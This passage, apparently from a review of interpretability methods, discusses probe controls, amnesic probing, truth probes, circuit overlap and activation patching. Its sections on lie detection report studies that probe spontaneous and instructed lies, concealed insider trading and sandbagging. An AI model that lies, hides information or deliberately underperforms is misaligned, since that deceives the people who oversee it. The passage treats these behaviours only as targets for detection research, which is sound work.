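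Controls have to match the shortcut a probe could use. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's study, that shortcut was a state's position in the written reasoning. One control shuffled the labels within each position, and another gave all states at the same position the same random label. On their own tasks, the real probes beat the shuffled-label control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama and 0.263 in Qwen.

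A probe can have high selectivity and still classify by a confound. In the format example, there are only two distinct training states, so a probe trained on shuffled labels would be right about 50 percent of the time. The real probe is right 100 percent of the time, so its selectivity is as high as it could be, but it still classifies by format. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, takes high selectivity to mean that the representation encodes the target property, which is too strong when the label has a confound.

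### Readable but unused

Even if a probe passes all these checks, the model may not use the property the probe recovers. To test whether BERT uses a property, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed it from the model's final hidden states and measured how well the model could still predict words.

To remove a property, they trained a linear classifier to detect it, then projected the states to remove the directions the classifier used. They repeated this with a new classifier on the projected states until no linear classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

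| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

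Probes could easily detect where phrases start and end, but removing this information did no harm. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.085 with how much the property mattered. Six properties are too few to show that the two are unrelated in general, but the phrase boundaries clearly show that a model doesn't necessarily use the information a probe can read.

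The random control is essential because removing many directions can badly damage word prediction even when they are chosen at random. Removing grammatical relations between words meant removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, which reduced word prediction accuracy to 7.1 percent. Removing 738 random directions reduced it to 12.3 percent.

A removal test can miss a property that the model uses, because it only detects use after the layer where the researcher removes the property. BERT may have used phrase boundaries earlier, as Elazar and colleagues suggest. The method also removes anything correlated with the property, and it leaves behind information that only a nonlinear classifier could find. The words were visible to BERT in this experiment, which made the task easy. When BERT had to predict hidden words, removing phrase boundaries did lower accuracy by about one percentage point.

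In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in a larger model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder to write each hidden state as a sum of a few learned features. They then ranked the features by their alignment with a truth probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer was to them. Only about 12 percent of the top features were on both lists.

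Removing features that were on both lists changed up to 27 percent of the answers. Removing equally large sets that were important only to the probe changed 6 percent, and removing random sets changed 1 percent. When the features were chosen on one half of the statements and tested on the other, the difference was smaller, with 12.2 percent of answers changed for the shared features and 8.5 percent for the probe-only features. The probe-only features therefore have some effect on the model's answers, but a probe's weights are still a poor guide to what drives those answers.

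The difference between what a probe can read and what a model uses is clearest when the model answers wrongly but a probe can still recover the right answer. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), the model had to report one of about 50 possible values. When it named the wrong candidate, a probe on the final layer recovered the correct value 73.9 percent of the time. Models also vary in how much they use the information a probe can read. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) recovered relations between concepts and their parent categories from four models, but in Qwen3-14B the directions it found had little influence on the model's predicted words.

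A probe can therefore transfer perfectly between two prompts even if the model uses the property on only one of them. This may have happened in Pradhan and colleagues' study of contested questions, where probes transferred between framings but shifting the hidden states affected the answers much more in one framing than in another.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

Failed transfer is just as ambiguous. The information may be missing, or the probe may have learned the wrong direction. The model may also use a state even when a probe scores low on it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. At the middle layers, replacing the objects' states changed the predicted count, although probes could recover little about the count from those states.

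Truth probes are a well-known case of failed transfer. A probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" often fails on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Levinstein and Herrmann reported this as a general weakness of such probes. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questioned that conclusion and proposed that the result depends more on the model. It counted any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer, a low bar that the format probe would pass with 0.75.

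Whether a probe transfers also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe on the simple statements at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 on, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, so they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both kinds of statement.

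A simple explanation is that the early probes detect whether the city and the country belong together. They do exactly when a plain statement is true or a negated one is false. The early result would then correspond to the reversed row of the format example, with the city-country match in place of format.

Poulis and colleagues' own analysis is consistent with this. They measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along a direction that reverses under negation and how much lay along one that doesn't. The shares were about 0.38 and 0.1 at layer 7 and about equal at layer 12, and by the middle layers the direction that doesn't reverse was dominant. A study would therefore have found that the model represents truth in plain and negated statements in opposite ways if it looked only at layer 7, but in a shared way if it looked only at a middle layer.

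Framing affected these probes too. Putting "Is the following correct?" before statements of simple facts made the probe directions nearly perpendicular to those learned without the question, and transfer dropped sharply at some layers. Probes also transferred poorly to harder statements. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country had an AUROC of only 0.57 on statements about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the information was readable but the first probe missed it.

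### Lies with and without instructions

Probes can also transfer better in one direction than in the other. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared instructed lies, which the prompt told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to tell, with spontaneous lies, which the model told because the situation gave it a reason to. A probe trained on spontaneous lies had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed ones, almost the same as a probe trained on instructed lies. The best probe trained on instructed lies reached 0.918 on spontaneous ones, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous lies.

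The gap was much wider when the probe had to distinguish invented claims, omissions and honest answers. When trained on instructed cases and tested on spontaneous ones, it correctly classified only 16 percent of inventions and 39 percent of omissions, but 99.5 percent of honest answers. It evidently classified most spontaneous lies as honest, and a shifted threshold could explain some of these errors. When trained on spontaneous cases and tested on instructed ones, it correctly classified 100 percent of inventions and 92 percent of omissions.

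Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them generalizes better. Another possible explanation is that a probe trained on the instructed set learns to detect the instruction to lie, which accompanies every lie in that set. The spontaneous set has no such instruction. Similarly, in the format example, a probe trained on data with balanced formats works throughout, while one trained on data where format matches the label does badly once that link is gone.

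Transfer results also depend on the token position. At the last token of the prompt, even the probe trained on spontaneous lies detected them with an AUROC of only 0.604. Any probe transferred to that position would probably do badly, because there is almost nothing there for a linear probe to find. Without the probe trained on spontaneous lies for comparison, a researcher could mistake the poor transfer for evidence that the model represents the two kinds of lie differently.

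### Restoring transfer by choosing directions

A probe that fails to transfer can sometimes work after a researcher restricts which directions it may use. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested the probes on three other datasets, including reports that conceal insider trading and cases of sandbagging, where the model deliberately underperforms. The AUROC was 0.706 on the insider-trading reports and 0.606 on sandbagging.

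They then reduced the states to their 100 principal components, the directions in which the role-play states vary most, and searched for the components that gave the best transfer. They fitted the probe's weights only on role-play data, but used labels from each new set to choose the components. They kept an average of 15 components for insider-trading reports and 14 for sandbagging, and the AUROC rose to 0.929 and 0.832. Probes trained directly on those sets reached 0.936 and 0.869.

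Yoo and Skapars scored the result on examples that the search hadn't used, so it isn't just a lucky fit. It is good evidence that the role-play data contained a direction that also works elsewhere, even though ordinary training didn't find it. This is like deleting the second coordinate in the format example.

But the search needs labeled examples of the second kind, so it doesn't show that a probe trained on role-play alone would transfer. Yoo and Skapars also had a language model read examples for each component and pick the components likely to generalize, without labels from the new sets. This raised the AUROC to 0.881 on insider-trading reports but only to 0.662 on sandbagging. They didn't test whether the probed model uses any of the selected components.

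### Which controls support which claim

The controls depend on what a researcher wants to conclude about two kinds of prompt, A and B.

| Claim | Controls it needs |
|---|---|
| A probe trained on A finds the same property in B | Format and other surface cues vary independently of the label in both kinds, and a classifier that sees only the text does clearly worse |
| This holds for a framing in general | Several wordings of the framing, with the score for each |
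| The result comes from the hidden states and not from memorization | Control labels that allow the same shortcuts, and test questions that are absent from training |
| The property isn't linearly readable in B | A probe trained on B also fails, at several layers and positions |
| No single linear probe works on both | Each kind's own probe succeeds, but one trained on both kinds together fails |
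| The model uses the property on both | Removing or replacing it changes the answers on each kind, and a random change of the same size doesn't |

Training a probe on both kinds of prompt together is a useful next step after a failed transfer, but its success doesn't show that the two kinds share a direction. Suppose prompts of kind A give the states $(y, 0)$ and prompts of kind B give $(0, y)$. A probe trained on A has weights (1, 0) and gives every B state a score of zero, so its AUROC on B is 0.5. A probe trained on both can have weights (1, 1) and classify everything correctly, even though the model stores the property in a separate direction for each kind.

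## How different computations can produce similar states

Even a probe that passes every one of these controls reads states the model has already produced. Cosine similarity and the logit lens do too, which limits what all three can show about shared computation. The argument has three premises:

1. Each diagnostic depends only on recorded states. If two prompts gave the same states, they would get the same scores, however the model had arrived at those states.
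2. A computation is a way of producing states. It includes what the model would have produced from other inputs, or with a different intermediate quantity.
3. A model can arrive at the same state, or nearly the same state, in more than one way.

Two prompts can therefore have high similarity scores even if the model processes them differently. The premise easiest to doubt is that a model can reach the same state in several ways, but a small example makes it plausible.

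Suppose a model completes "The larger of 7 and 3 is" and "The first of 7 and 3 is". For "larger" it has to compare the numbers, while for "first" it only has to copy one of them. Both computations can leave a state at the last token that encodes 7. If they do, the final states would have a high cosine similarity, and the logit lens would give "7" for both in the late layers. A probe trained to read the answer from "larger" prompts would also read it from "first" prompts. Changing the numbers to "3 and 7" would reveal the difference, because the correct answer is then 7 for "larger" and 3 for "first".

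| Numbers in the prompt | Answer for "larger" | Answer for "first" |
|---|---|---|
| 7 and 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 and 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 and 9 | 9 | 2 |

Once the numbers are swapped, the lens gives different answers for the two prompts and the cosine probably falls. Both diagnostics can detect that the computations differ, but only on numbers for which the two rules give different answers. The answer probe wouldn't detect this on any numbers, because it tests whether the model encodes answers in the same form on both kinds of prompt, and comparing and copying can both produce answers in that form. After the swap, it would correctly read 7 from one state and 3 from the other, so its transfer would look perfect.

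Different states don't imply different computations either. On "The larger of 7 and 3 is" and "The larger of 2 and 9 is", the model could apply the same rule, using the same heads to compare the numbers and the same heads to copy the larger one. The answers are 7 and 9, so the logit lens readings differ and the cosine similarity may be low. The intermediate result also differs, since the larger number comes first in one prompt and second in the other.

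A model applies the same weights to every prompt, so if "the computation" means the whole network, any two prompts trivially share one. Whether they share a computation is a real question only at a finer level of description, such as whether the model compares the two numbers at all.

### The same lens reading before different answers

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, the study mentioned earlier, provides a real example. Llama-3.2-3B had to count ten repetitions of "apple", with the instruction worded in five different ways. The table shows the number that the logit lens ranked highest before and after layer 26, near the end of the model.

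| Wording | Entering layer 26 | After layer 26 | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| "How many" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| List first | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Tally | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Simple | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The MLP in layer 26 separates the original wording from the "how many" wording. The "how many" and "tally" wordings have different readings entering that layer but produce the same final answer. Five prompts are enough to show that you can't tell what the model will do next from whether two prompts' readings agree at one layer.

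The shared reading of 10 may not be a count, because with the original wording the lens also gave 10 at this point for lists of 11 and 12 words. The underlying states must also have differed in some way that the top number doesn't show, or the later layers would have processed them the same way. The study used one prompt per wording, so it can't show how common such cases are.

### More layers and more inputs

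Careful researchers usually compare states at several layers and for many pairs of prompts. If two kinds of prompt have similar states at every layer and over many inputs, there are fewer possible explanations for the similarity.

There are 90 ordered pairs of different digits, and the larger digit comes first in 45 of them. Choosing the larger digit and choosing the first digit therefore give the same answer on half of all pairs, and the chance that they agree on ten randomly drawn pairs is about 1 in 1,000. But if the dataset always lists the larger digit first, they agree on every pair, and adding more pairs of that kind wouldn't distinguish them. To tell the two computations apart, the researcher has to think of the alternative and include inputs on which the answers differ.

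Varying the inputs can't separate two computations that always give the same answer. A model could find the larger number by comparing the two, or by working out

$$\frac{a+b+|a-b|}{2}$$

which for 7 and 3 is (10 + 4)/2 = 7. The outputs would match on all numbers. The intermediate states should differ, since only the formula needs the sum of the numbers, and a probe for the sum at a middle layer might find this out. (It might also find a sum that the model computes and never uses.)

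Similar states are stronger evidence of similar computation when they come from one model than when they come from two. If two prompts produced exactly the same states at every position in the output of layer 10, the model would do the same computation for both from layer 11 on. In practice, different prompts almost never produce identical states, and most comparisons cover only the last position, although later layers also use earlier positions. Even if the cosine similarity at the last token is high in every layer, the states there can still differ, and so can the states at earlier positions.

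Sun and Toneva give the best evidence for the reply, using their hand-coded transformers that check a list of ten numbers by sorting or counting. They generated 100 networks with different architectures and weights for each of six algorithms. Their score depends on whether a network's hidden states are closer to those of another network with the same algorithm or to those of a network with a different one. Two sets of states are closer if a linear map converts one into the other more accurately. The score is 0 if the network with the same algorithm is always closer and 1 if either network is equally likely to be closer. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms but 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

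Similarity between states can distinguish algorithms when there are many implementations of each. We don't have those when we compare two prompts in one trained model. Sun and Toneva can generate variants of a pretrained model by altering components that don't contribute to its behavior on a task, but this requires knowing which components do contribute.

### What comparisons between networks establish

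Much of the theory about similar states concerns different networks given the same input. In a survey of this work, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, note that similar representations can give different outputs and that similar outputs can come from different representations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove both for networks with two linear layers:

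$$h=W_1x,\qquad \hat y=W_2h$$

For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ changes the hidden states but not the outputs, because it is a change of coordinates like those that alter cosines. Changing only $W_2$ alters the outputs and leaves the hidden states the same. Braun and colleagues work out the complete set of weights that solve a given task, and most of this set allows almost any arrangement of the hidden states. In one example, they chose weights for which the hidden states, plotted as points, formed the outline of an elephant.

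This freedom disappears if the weights are chosen so that small random errors in them do as little damage as possible. The training data then determines all the dot products between hidden states. Requiring robustness to input noise or good performance on new data doesn't remove the freedom. This result partly supports the use of similarity measures, since training that favors small weights may push networks towards solutions whose representations reflect the task. But only certain training methods have this tendency, so a researcher can't assume it of every network.

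Braun and colleagues also used a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden neurons, trained to recognize handwritten digits. They reshaped its hidden states for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing its predicted label for any training image.

None of this applies directly to two prompts in one model. Both prompts go through the same $W_1$ and $W_2$, so no $Q$ applies to only one of them, and a linear network can't process them differently. A transformer can, because its attention patterns and active MLP units depend on the prompt. The theorem shows that representation and function can vary independently, but experiments on transformers are needed to test whether they do for a given pair of prompts.

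*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* seems to conclude the opposite, that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. It defines two representations of an input as representationally similar if neither adds information about the input beyond what the other provides. Any quantity that depends only on the input can then be recovered equally well from either one. Functional similarity doesn't guarantee representational similarity, because two representations can support the same task while keeping different details that the task doesn't need.

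The two results are compatible because "function" means something different in each. Braun and colleagues use it to mean what the network outputs. In the usable-information framework, it means what the best possible readout could output, whether or not the network has such a readout.

The framework also compares representations of the same input, but one can adapt it to the number prompts by treating the pair of numbers as the input, and "larger" and "first" as two ways of encoding it. If the final states held only the answers, they wouldn't be representationally similar, because you can't work out the first number from the larger one. They would be similar if both states held both numbers, but the model could still compare the numbers on one prompt and copy by position on the other. The guarantee covers what someone could compute from the states, which may be much more than the model computed.

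### Overlap between circuits

Circuit comparisons get closer to the computation itself. To find the circuit for a kind of prompt, researchers estimate how much each connection between components affects the answer, usually from how the answer would change if that connection carried its signal from a different prompt. They keep the connections, or edges, with the largest effects. If $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the edges they keep for prompts of kinds A and B, the edge overlap is

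$$J=\frac{|E_A\cap E_B|}{|E_A\cup E_B|}$$

If two circuits of 100 edges share 50, they have 150 distinct edges in total, so their overlap is 50/150, or 33 percent. An overlap of 50 percent would mean that each circuit shares two thirds of its edges with the other.

An overlap between circuits, like a cosine, needs reference points. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, provide a ceiling and a floor for models that grade text on a scale of 1 to 5. For the ceiling, they randomly split one task's prompts in half and traced a circuit on each half. These two circuits differ only because the estimates are noisy. For the floor, they used random edges, which overlap by 0.7 to 5 percent, and circuits for different judging tasks, which overlap by 24 to 49 percent.

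They then traced circuits on two paraphrases of the prompts. The first rewords the instruction, for example from "how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" to "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence". The second also renames the labels in the prompt, for example changing "Sentence:" to "Input:". The table gives edge overlaps for circuits of 100 edges.

| Model and task | Two halves of the data | Instruction reworded | Labels renamed too |
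|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammar | 75.6% | 67.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, similarity of sentences | 75.2% | 59.6% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whether one statement follows from another | 61.7% | 74.0% | 48.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B, grammar | 34.9% | 56.2% | 34.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B, similarity of sentences | 77.2% | 59.4% | 45.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B, whether one statement follows from another | 64.8% | 53.6% | 43.1% |

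Rewording the instruction leaves an average overlap of 62 percent, close to the 65 percent between two halves of the same data. Feldhus and colleagues conclude that rewording changes the circuit about as much as drawing a new sample of prompts does. The averages support this, although individual rows vary a lot. The overlap between halves isn't a strict upper limit, because each half contains fewer prompts and so gives a noisier circuit. In two rows, the overlap after rewording is higher.

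Renaming the labels, as when "Sentence:" becomes "Input:", lowers the average edge overlap to 42 percent, and all but one of the values in that column fall within the range for different judging tasks. The circuits still share 51 to 66 percent of their components, so it is more likely that similar components pass the information along different connections than that the model judges grammar by another method. A researcher who saw only the edge overlaps might conclude that the method had changed.

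Feldhus and colleagues also traced the same prompts with a variant of their method that computes gradients by different rules. At 200 edges, the two methods' circuits overlapped by an average of 43 percent in Qwen and 41 percent in Gemma, less than the circuits that a single method found for reworded prompts. In a smaller test on ten prompt pairs, circuits from a third method, which tests edges one at a time, overlapped with those from the original method by only 2 to 3 percent. If a model has several routes to the same answer, each method may find different ones. Overlaps between prompts are therefore comparable only when they are measured with the same method, and a low overlap doesn't rule out equivalent routes.

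Circuits can also show which part of a computation two prompts share. Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of one pair of sentences 3 out of 5, then answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. To study this kind of inconsistency, Feldhus and colleagues traced separate circuits for ratings and for yes/no answers. On the grammar task, 3 of the 17 attention heads they analyzed appeared in both circuits, 9 only in the rating circuit and 5 only in the yes/no circuit. They attribute the judgment to the shared part, which also includes MLPs, and the inconsistency to the heads that turn the judgment into an answer, which differ between the two formats.

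### Circuits tested on variants of the same task

Edge overlap doesn't show whether the circuit for one kind of prompt would work on the other. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this directly in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote 32 variants of four simple tasks, changing the sentence structure, the complexity or the subject matter but not the rule that links question and answer. In one task, entity binding, the prompt lists which object is in which box, such as a key in box D and a rose in box C, and the model has to name the object in one of the boxes. Some variants differ only in whether the question is about the first object listed, the second and so on.

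They measured each circuit's faithfulness, which is how much of the model's behavior survives when only the circuit runs normally:

$$f=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. It is measured with only the circuit intact ($C$), with the whole model intact ($G$) and with nothing intact ($\varnothing$). Everything outside the intact part gets its signals from a different prompt. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model. A circuit transfers to another variant if it scores about as well there as that variant's own circuit, allowing for noise.

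| Outcome | Pairs of variants | Median edge overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits transfer | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one transfers | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither transfers | 7 | 0.45 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transfer in both directions, so prompts that a person would say involve the same task often have circuits that can't replace each other. For entity binding in Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for the first object has a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth object.

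This is weaker evidence for separate mechanisms than it might seem. When only one circuit in a pair transfers, it may contain the other. For example, a circuit for a harder version of a task might include everything the easier version needs. Rai and colleagues note this and treat the 7 pairs where neither circuit transfers as the strongest evidence. The results also come mostly from one task, entity binding, whose variants make up 101 of the 136 pairs. In all 9 pairs for completing a repeated sequence, the circuits transferred both ways.

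Pairs that transfer both ways have nearly the same median edge overlap as pairs that transfer only one way, so a researcher couldn't tell them apart by counting shared edges. Whether a circuit works on the other prompts depends on which edges it lacks.

Pooling two kinds of prompt to look for a single circuit is also risky. Rai and colleagues pooled arithmetic and entity-binding prompts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the two tasks have separate circuits that score close to zero or below on each other's prompts. The pooled circuit scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as well as the separate circuits did on their own tasks. Of its edges, 28 percent were in both separate circuits, 15 percent only in the arithmetic circuit and 55 percent only in the entity-binding circuit. So a faithful circuit for a mixed set of prompts may contain two separate mechanisms, just as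 a probe trained on two kinds of prompt may combine two separate directions.

### Arithmetic in digits and in words

de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, compared "44 + 22 =" with "forty-four plus twenty-two equals" and its Spanish and Italian translations. They tested 13 models on 2,000 problems and estimated how much each individual MLP unit contributed to the model's preference for its answer to the addition over its answer to the matching subtraction. The circuit for a format is the 1 percent of units that contributed most.

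| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the circuit for digits |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

An overlap of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the units in each circuit are also in the other. Random sets of this size would share about 1 percent of their units, so even the Italian figure of about 13 percent is far above chance.

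Models whose English and digit circuits overlapped more were also more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, though with 13 models the Italian result could be chance. Within a model, answers to problems written in words were more often correct when the model relied more on the digit circuit. It was almost always wrong when it barely used that circuit, and often wrong even when it did use it.

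De Varda and colleagues deliberately traced the units behind whatever answer the model gave, right or wrong. Most Italian answers were wrong, so the Italian circuit mainly reflects how the models get Italian sums wrong. The low overlaps therefore don't show that a correct Italian sum uses a different mechanism from a sum in digits, and the results for individual problems suggest that correct Italian sums draw more on the same units.

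In Llama-3.1-8B, use of the digit circuit predicted correct answers as well as or better than two trained probes, and it needed no labeled data. The entropy of the model's output, a measure of its uncertainty, predicted them at least as well. De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that finding shared units doesn't show which algorithm they carry out, or whether it is the same one in each format.

### Why two studies of task heads disagree

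The two studies of attention heads mentioned earlier compared prompts that give instructions with prompts that give worked examples. Davidson and colleagues found mostly different heads for the two kinds of prompt, while Yang and colleagues found mostly the same ones. These results seem to conflict, but the two teams chose heads by quite different criteria.

To choose attention heads, Davidson and colleagues averaged each head's output over prompts on which the model succeeded at a task, inserted this average into an uninformative prompt, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They kept the 20 heads with the largest effects across all tasks. A function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs for one task. Adding it to the residual stream can make the model perform the task without an instruction or example. In the best models, the vectors from instructions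 raised accuracy from below 20 percent to above 50 percent.

To choose attention heads, Yang and colleagues applied the logit lens to each head's output and checked whether the ten highest-ranked tokens included a word for the task, such as "city" for naming capitals. A head qualified if this happened on at least 10 percent of the model's correctly answered prompts in one style.

| | Function-vector heads | Lexical task heads |
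|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Effect on the right answer | Task words in the head's decoded output |
| Number of heads | Always 20 | However many qualify |
| Scope | One set for all tasks | A separate set for each of 17 tasks |
| Shared by instructions and examples | 4 of 20 in Llama-3.1-8B, 7 of 20 in Llama-3.2-3B | 73 percent on average |

Parts of the function-vector method probably understate the overlap. Only the top 20 heads are compared, so a head ranked 15th for examples and 25th for instructions counts as unshared. The effects for instructions were also smaller and spread over more heads, so their ranking is less clear-cut. The uninformative prompts differed too. For examples they were lists with shuffled answers, and for instructions they were unrelated text or instructions for another task. A head could therefore score highly for examples because it helps the model recover from misleading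 examples, which the instruction prompts don't contain. Still, sharing 4 heads out of 20 is well above chance, since two random sets of 20 from Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads would share fewer than one on average.

Davidson and colleagues found further signs of a partial connection. They built function vectors from heads found with one kind of prompt, using those heads' outputs on the other kind. Combining heads found with instructions and outputs from examples mostly worked better than the reverse, so those heads seem to play some part in both. In most models, adding both function vectors helped more than adding either alone, which suggests that the two vectors contain different information. But for some models and tests, adding the same vector twice helped about as much. Davidson and colleagues say they can't rule out a common task representation that their method misses.

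The lexical criterion has the opposite bias. It counts only heads whose output decodes into words for the task, where we would most expect two descriptions of the same task to converge, and misses task representations that don't decode into words. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the model probably detects the task differently when it has to infer it from examples. Both studies' results would make sense if the model identifies the task through partly different computations and then represents it in a common form. This conjecture is reasonable, but comparing head counts can't confirm it.

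Two prompts could also share the same lexical task heads but differ in whether those heads are active enough to produce the right answer. Prompts that led to wrong answers activated fewer of these heads, and more weakly, than prompts that led to right ones. Ambiguous examples had a similar effect. When the task was to name a product's maker, an example pairing the missile Hwasong-6 with North Korea weakened the heads for "company" and strengthened those for "country". In one such case, the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge".

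A shared head does not always have the same function, either. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, head 25 in layer 16 writes words for "cities" when the task is to name a capital and words for "companies" when the task is to name a product's maker. A count of shared heads would include it for both tasks, so Yang and colleagues also tested what the heads' outputs do by inserting them into bare prompts such as "Japan:". Outputs recorded on instructions and on examples raised accuracy by similar amounts, but outputs recorded on a related task, such as naming the currency, did not have the same effect.

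## Moving internal states from one prompt to another

Researchers can move internal states between two full prompts as well as into bare ones, which tests whether the model can use a state from one prompt while it works on the other. Lincroft and colleagues describe the procedure as three runs, with "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the source prompt and "The Colosseum is in" as the target:

1. Run the source prompt and save the hidden state at a chosen layer and position, or the output of one component such as an attention head.
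2. Run the target prompt normally and record its answer.
3. Run the target prompt again, but replace its state at the chosen place with the saved one. The remaining layers then compute from the replaced state.

If the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome" in the third run, the saved state was enough to change the answer. Researchers usually repeat the third run for many layers and positions. Some papers call this method an interchange intervention, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats as a synonym for activation patching.

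If the output changes to "Paris", the patch could have moved either the landmark or the finished answer. Prompts with different numbers can separate such possibilities. For example, in the source prompt "The larger of 3 and 7 is", the answer, 7, is the second number. The table gives the expected answers for two "first of" target prompts.

| What the patched state conveys | "The first of 2 and 9 is" | "The first of 9 and 2 is" |
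|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 2 | 9 |
| The operation, "choose the larger" | 9 | 9 |
| The position of the answer, "second" | 9 | 2 |
| The finished answer | 7 | 7 |

Both targets are necessary. An answer of 9 on the first could come from either the operation or the position, and on the second it could come from either the operation or the patch having no effect. Only an answer of 9 on both would mean that the patch had made the model compare the target's numbers instead of copying the first number.

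A patch in a late layer is likely to give 7 on both. After the last layer, a patch always transfers the whole prediction, as in the swaps between ambiguous words. A few layers earlier, the state may already encode 7, and the remaining layers only output it. A patch from "The second of 3 and 7 is" would then have the same effect, so the result doesn't show how the model arrived at 7. To move the operation, the patch has to be made before the model applies the operation to the source's numbers, and perhaps at the word "larger" instead of the last token.

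Patches often shift the scores without changing the top answer. When both prompts have the same two possible answers, A and B, *Test, then Route* (2026) measures the shift as

$$R=\frac{d_{\text{patched}}-d_{\text{target}}}{d_{\text{source}}-d_{\text{target}}}$$

where $d$ is the logit of A minus the logit of B in each run. $R$ is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it moves the target's score all the way to the source's. A patch can also damage the model so badly that A overtakes B when neither is a likely answer any more. *Test, then Route* therefore counts a change of answer only if A and B together still have at least 30 percent of the probability.

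### Four kinds of evidence about an attention head

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested whether weaker evidence about an attention head predicts that its state will transfer. The study used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, all instruction-tuned, and five kinds of task: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times. It separates four kinds of evidence:

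- The model *needs* the head if setting its output to zero damages one kind of task more than the others.
- The task is *readable* from the head if a simple probe can identify it from the head's output.
- The damage is *repairable in place* if restoring the head's normal output, on the same prompt, undoes it.
- The computation is *transferable* if moving the head's output into a prompt that asks for a different operation makes the model carry out the source's operation there.

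Factual questions served as a sixth, control task, which made 18 combinations of model and task. In 13 of them, Quirke found a set of five heads whose removal clearly affected that task more than the others. Probes on the selected heads identified the task with 76 to 93 percent accuracy. But probes on randomly chosen heads from the same layers separated the tasks at least as well, so a task can be read from more than just the heads it depends on.

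The clearest case is time arithmetic in Qwen, where the task is to give the time a certain number of hours before or after a given time. Removing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, which divides its probability by about 6.5. The largest drop on any other task was 0.486. For the top-ranked head, restoring its output at prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage from removing it, compared with only 6% at answer positions. This head therefore passed the first three tests.

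Quirke then moved the head's output from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the source's answer rose by 1.209, which made that answer about 3.4 times as probable. In a control patch between prompts that asked for the same operation, it rose by 1.338, making the answer about 3.8 times as probable. Impossible and wrongly formatted answers also became more probable, so the head had moved general information about the source prompt, not addition specifically.

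The head is in the first layer, where its only input is the prompt's token vectors, so a portable representation of addition would be surprising there. The other cases include heads from later layers, and none of them transferred cleanly either.

| Model and task | Layer (from 0) | Damage repaired at prompt positions | Change in log-probability of the source's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | 0 | 0.82 | +1.209 |
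| Llama, digits | 0 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | 8 | 0.95 | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparison | 6 | 1.04 | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | 25 | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparison | 8 | 0.95 | +0.126 |

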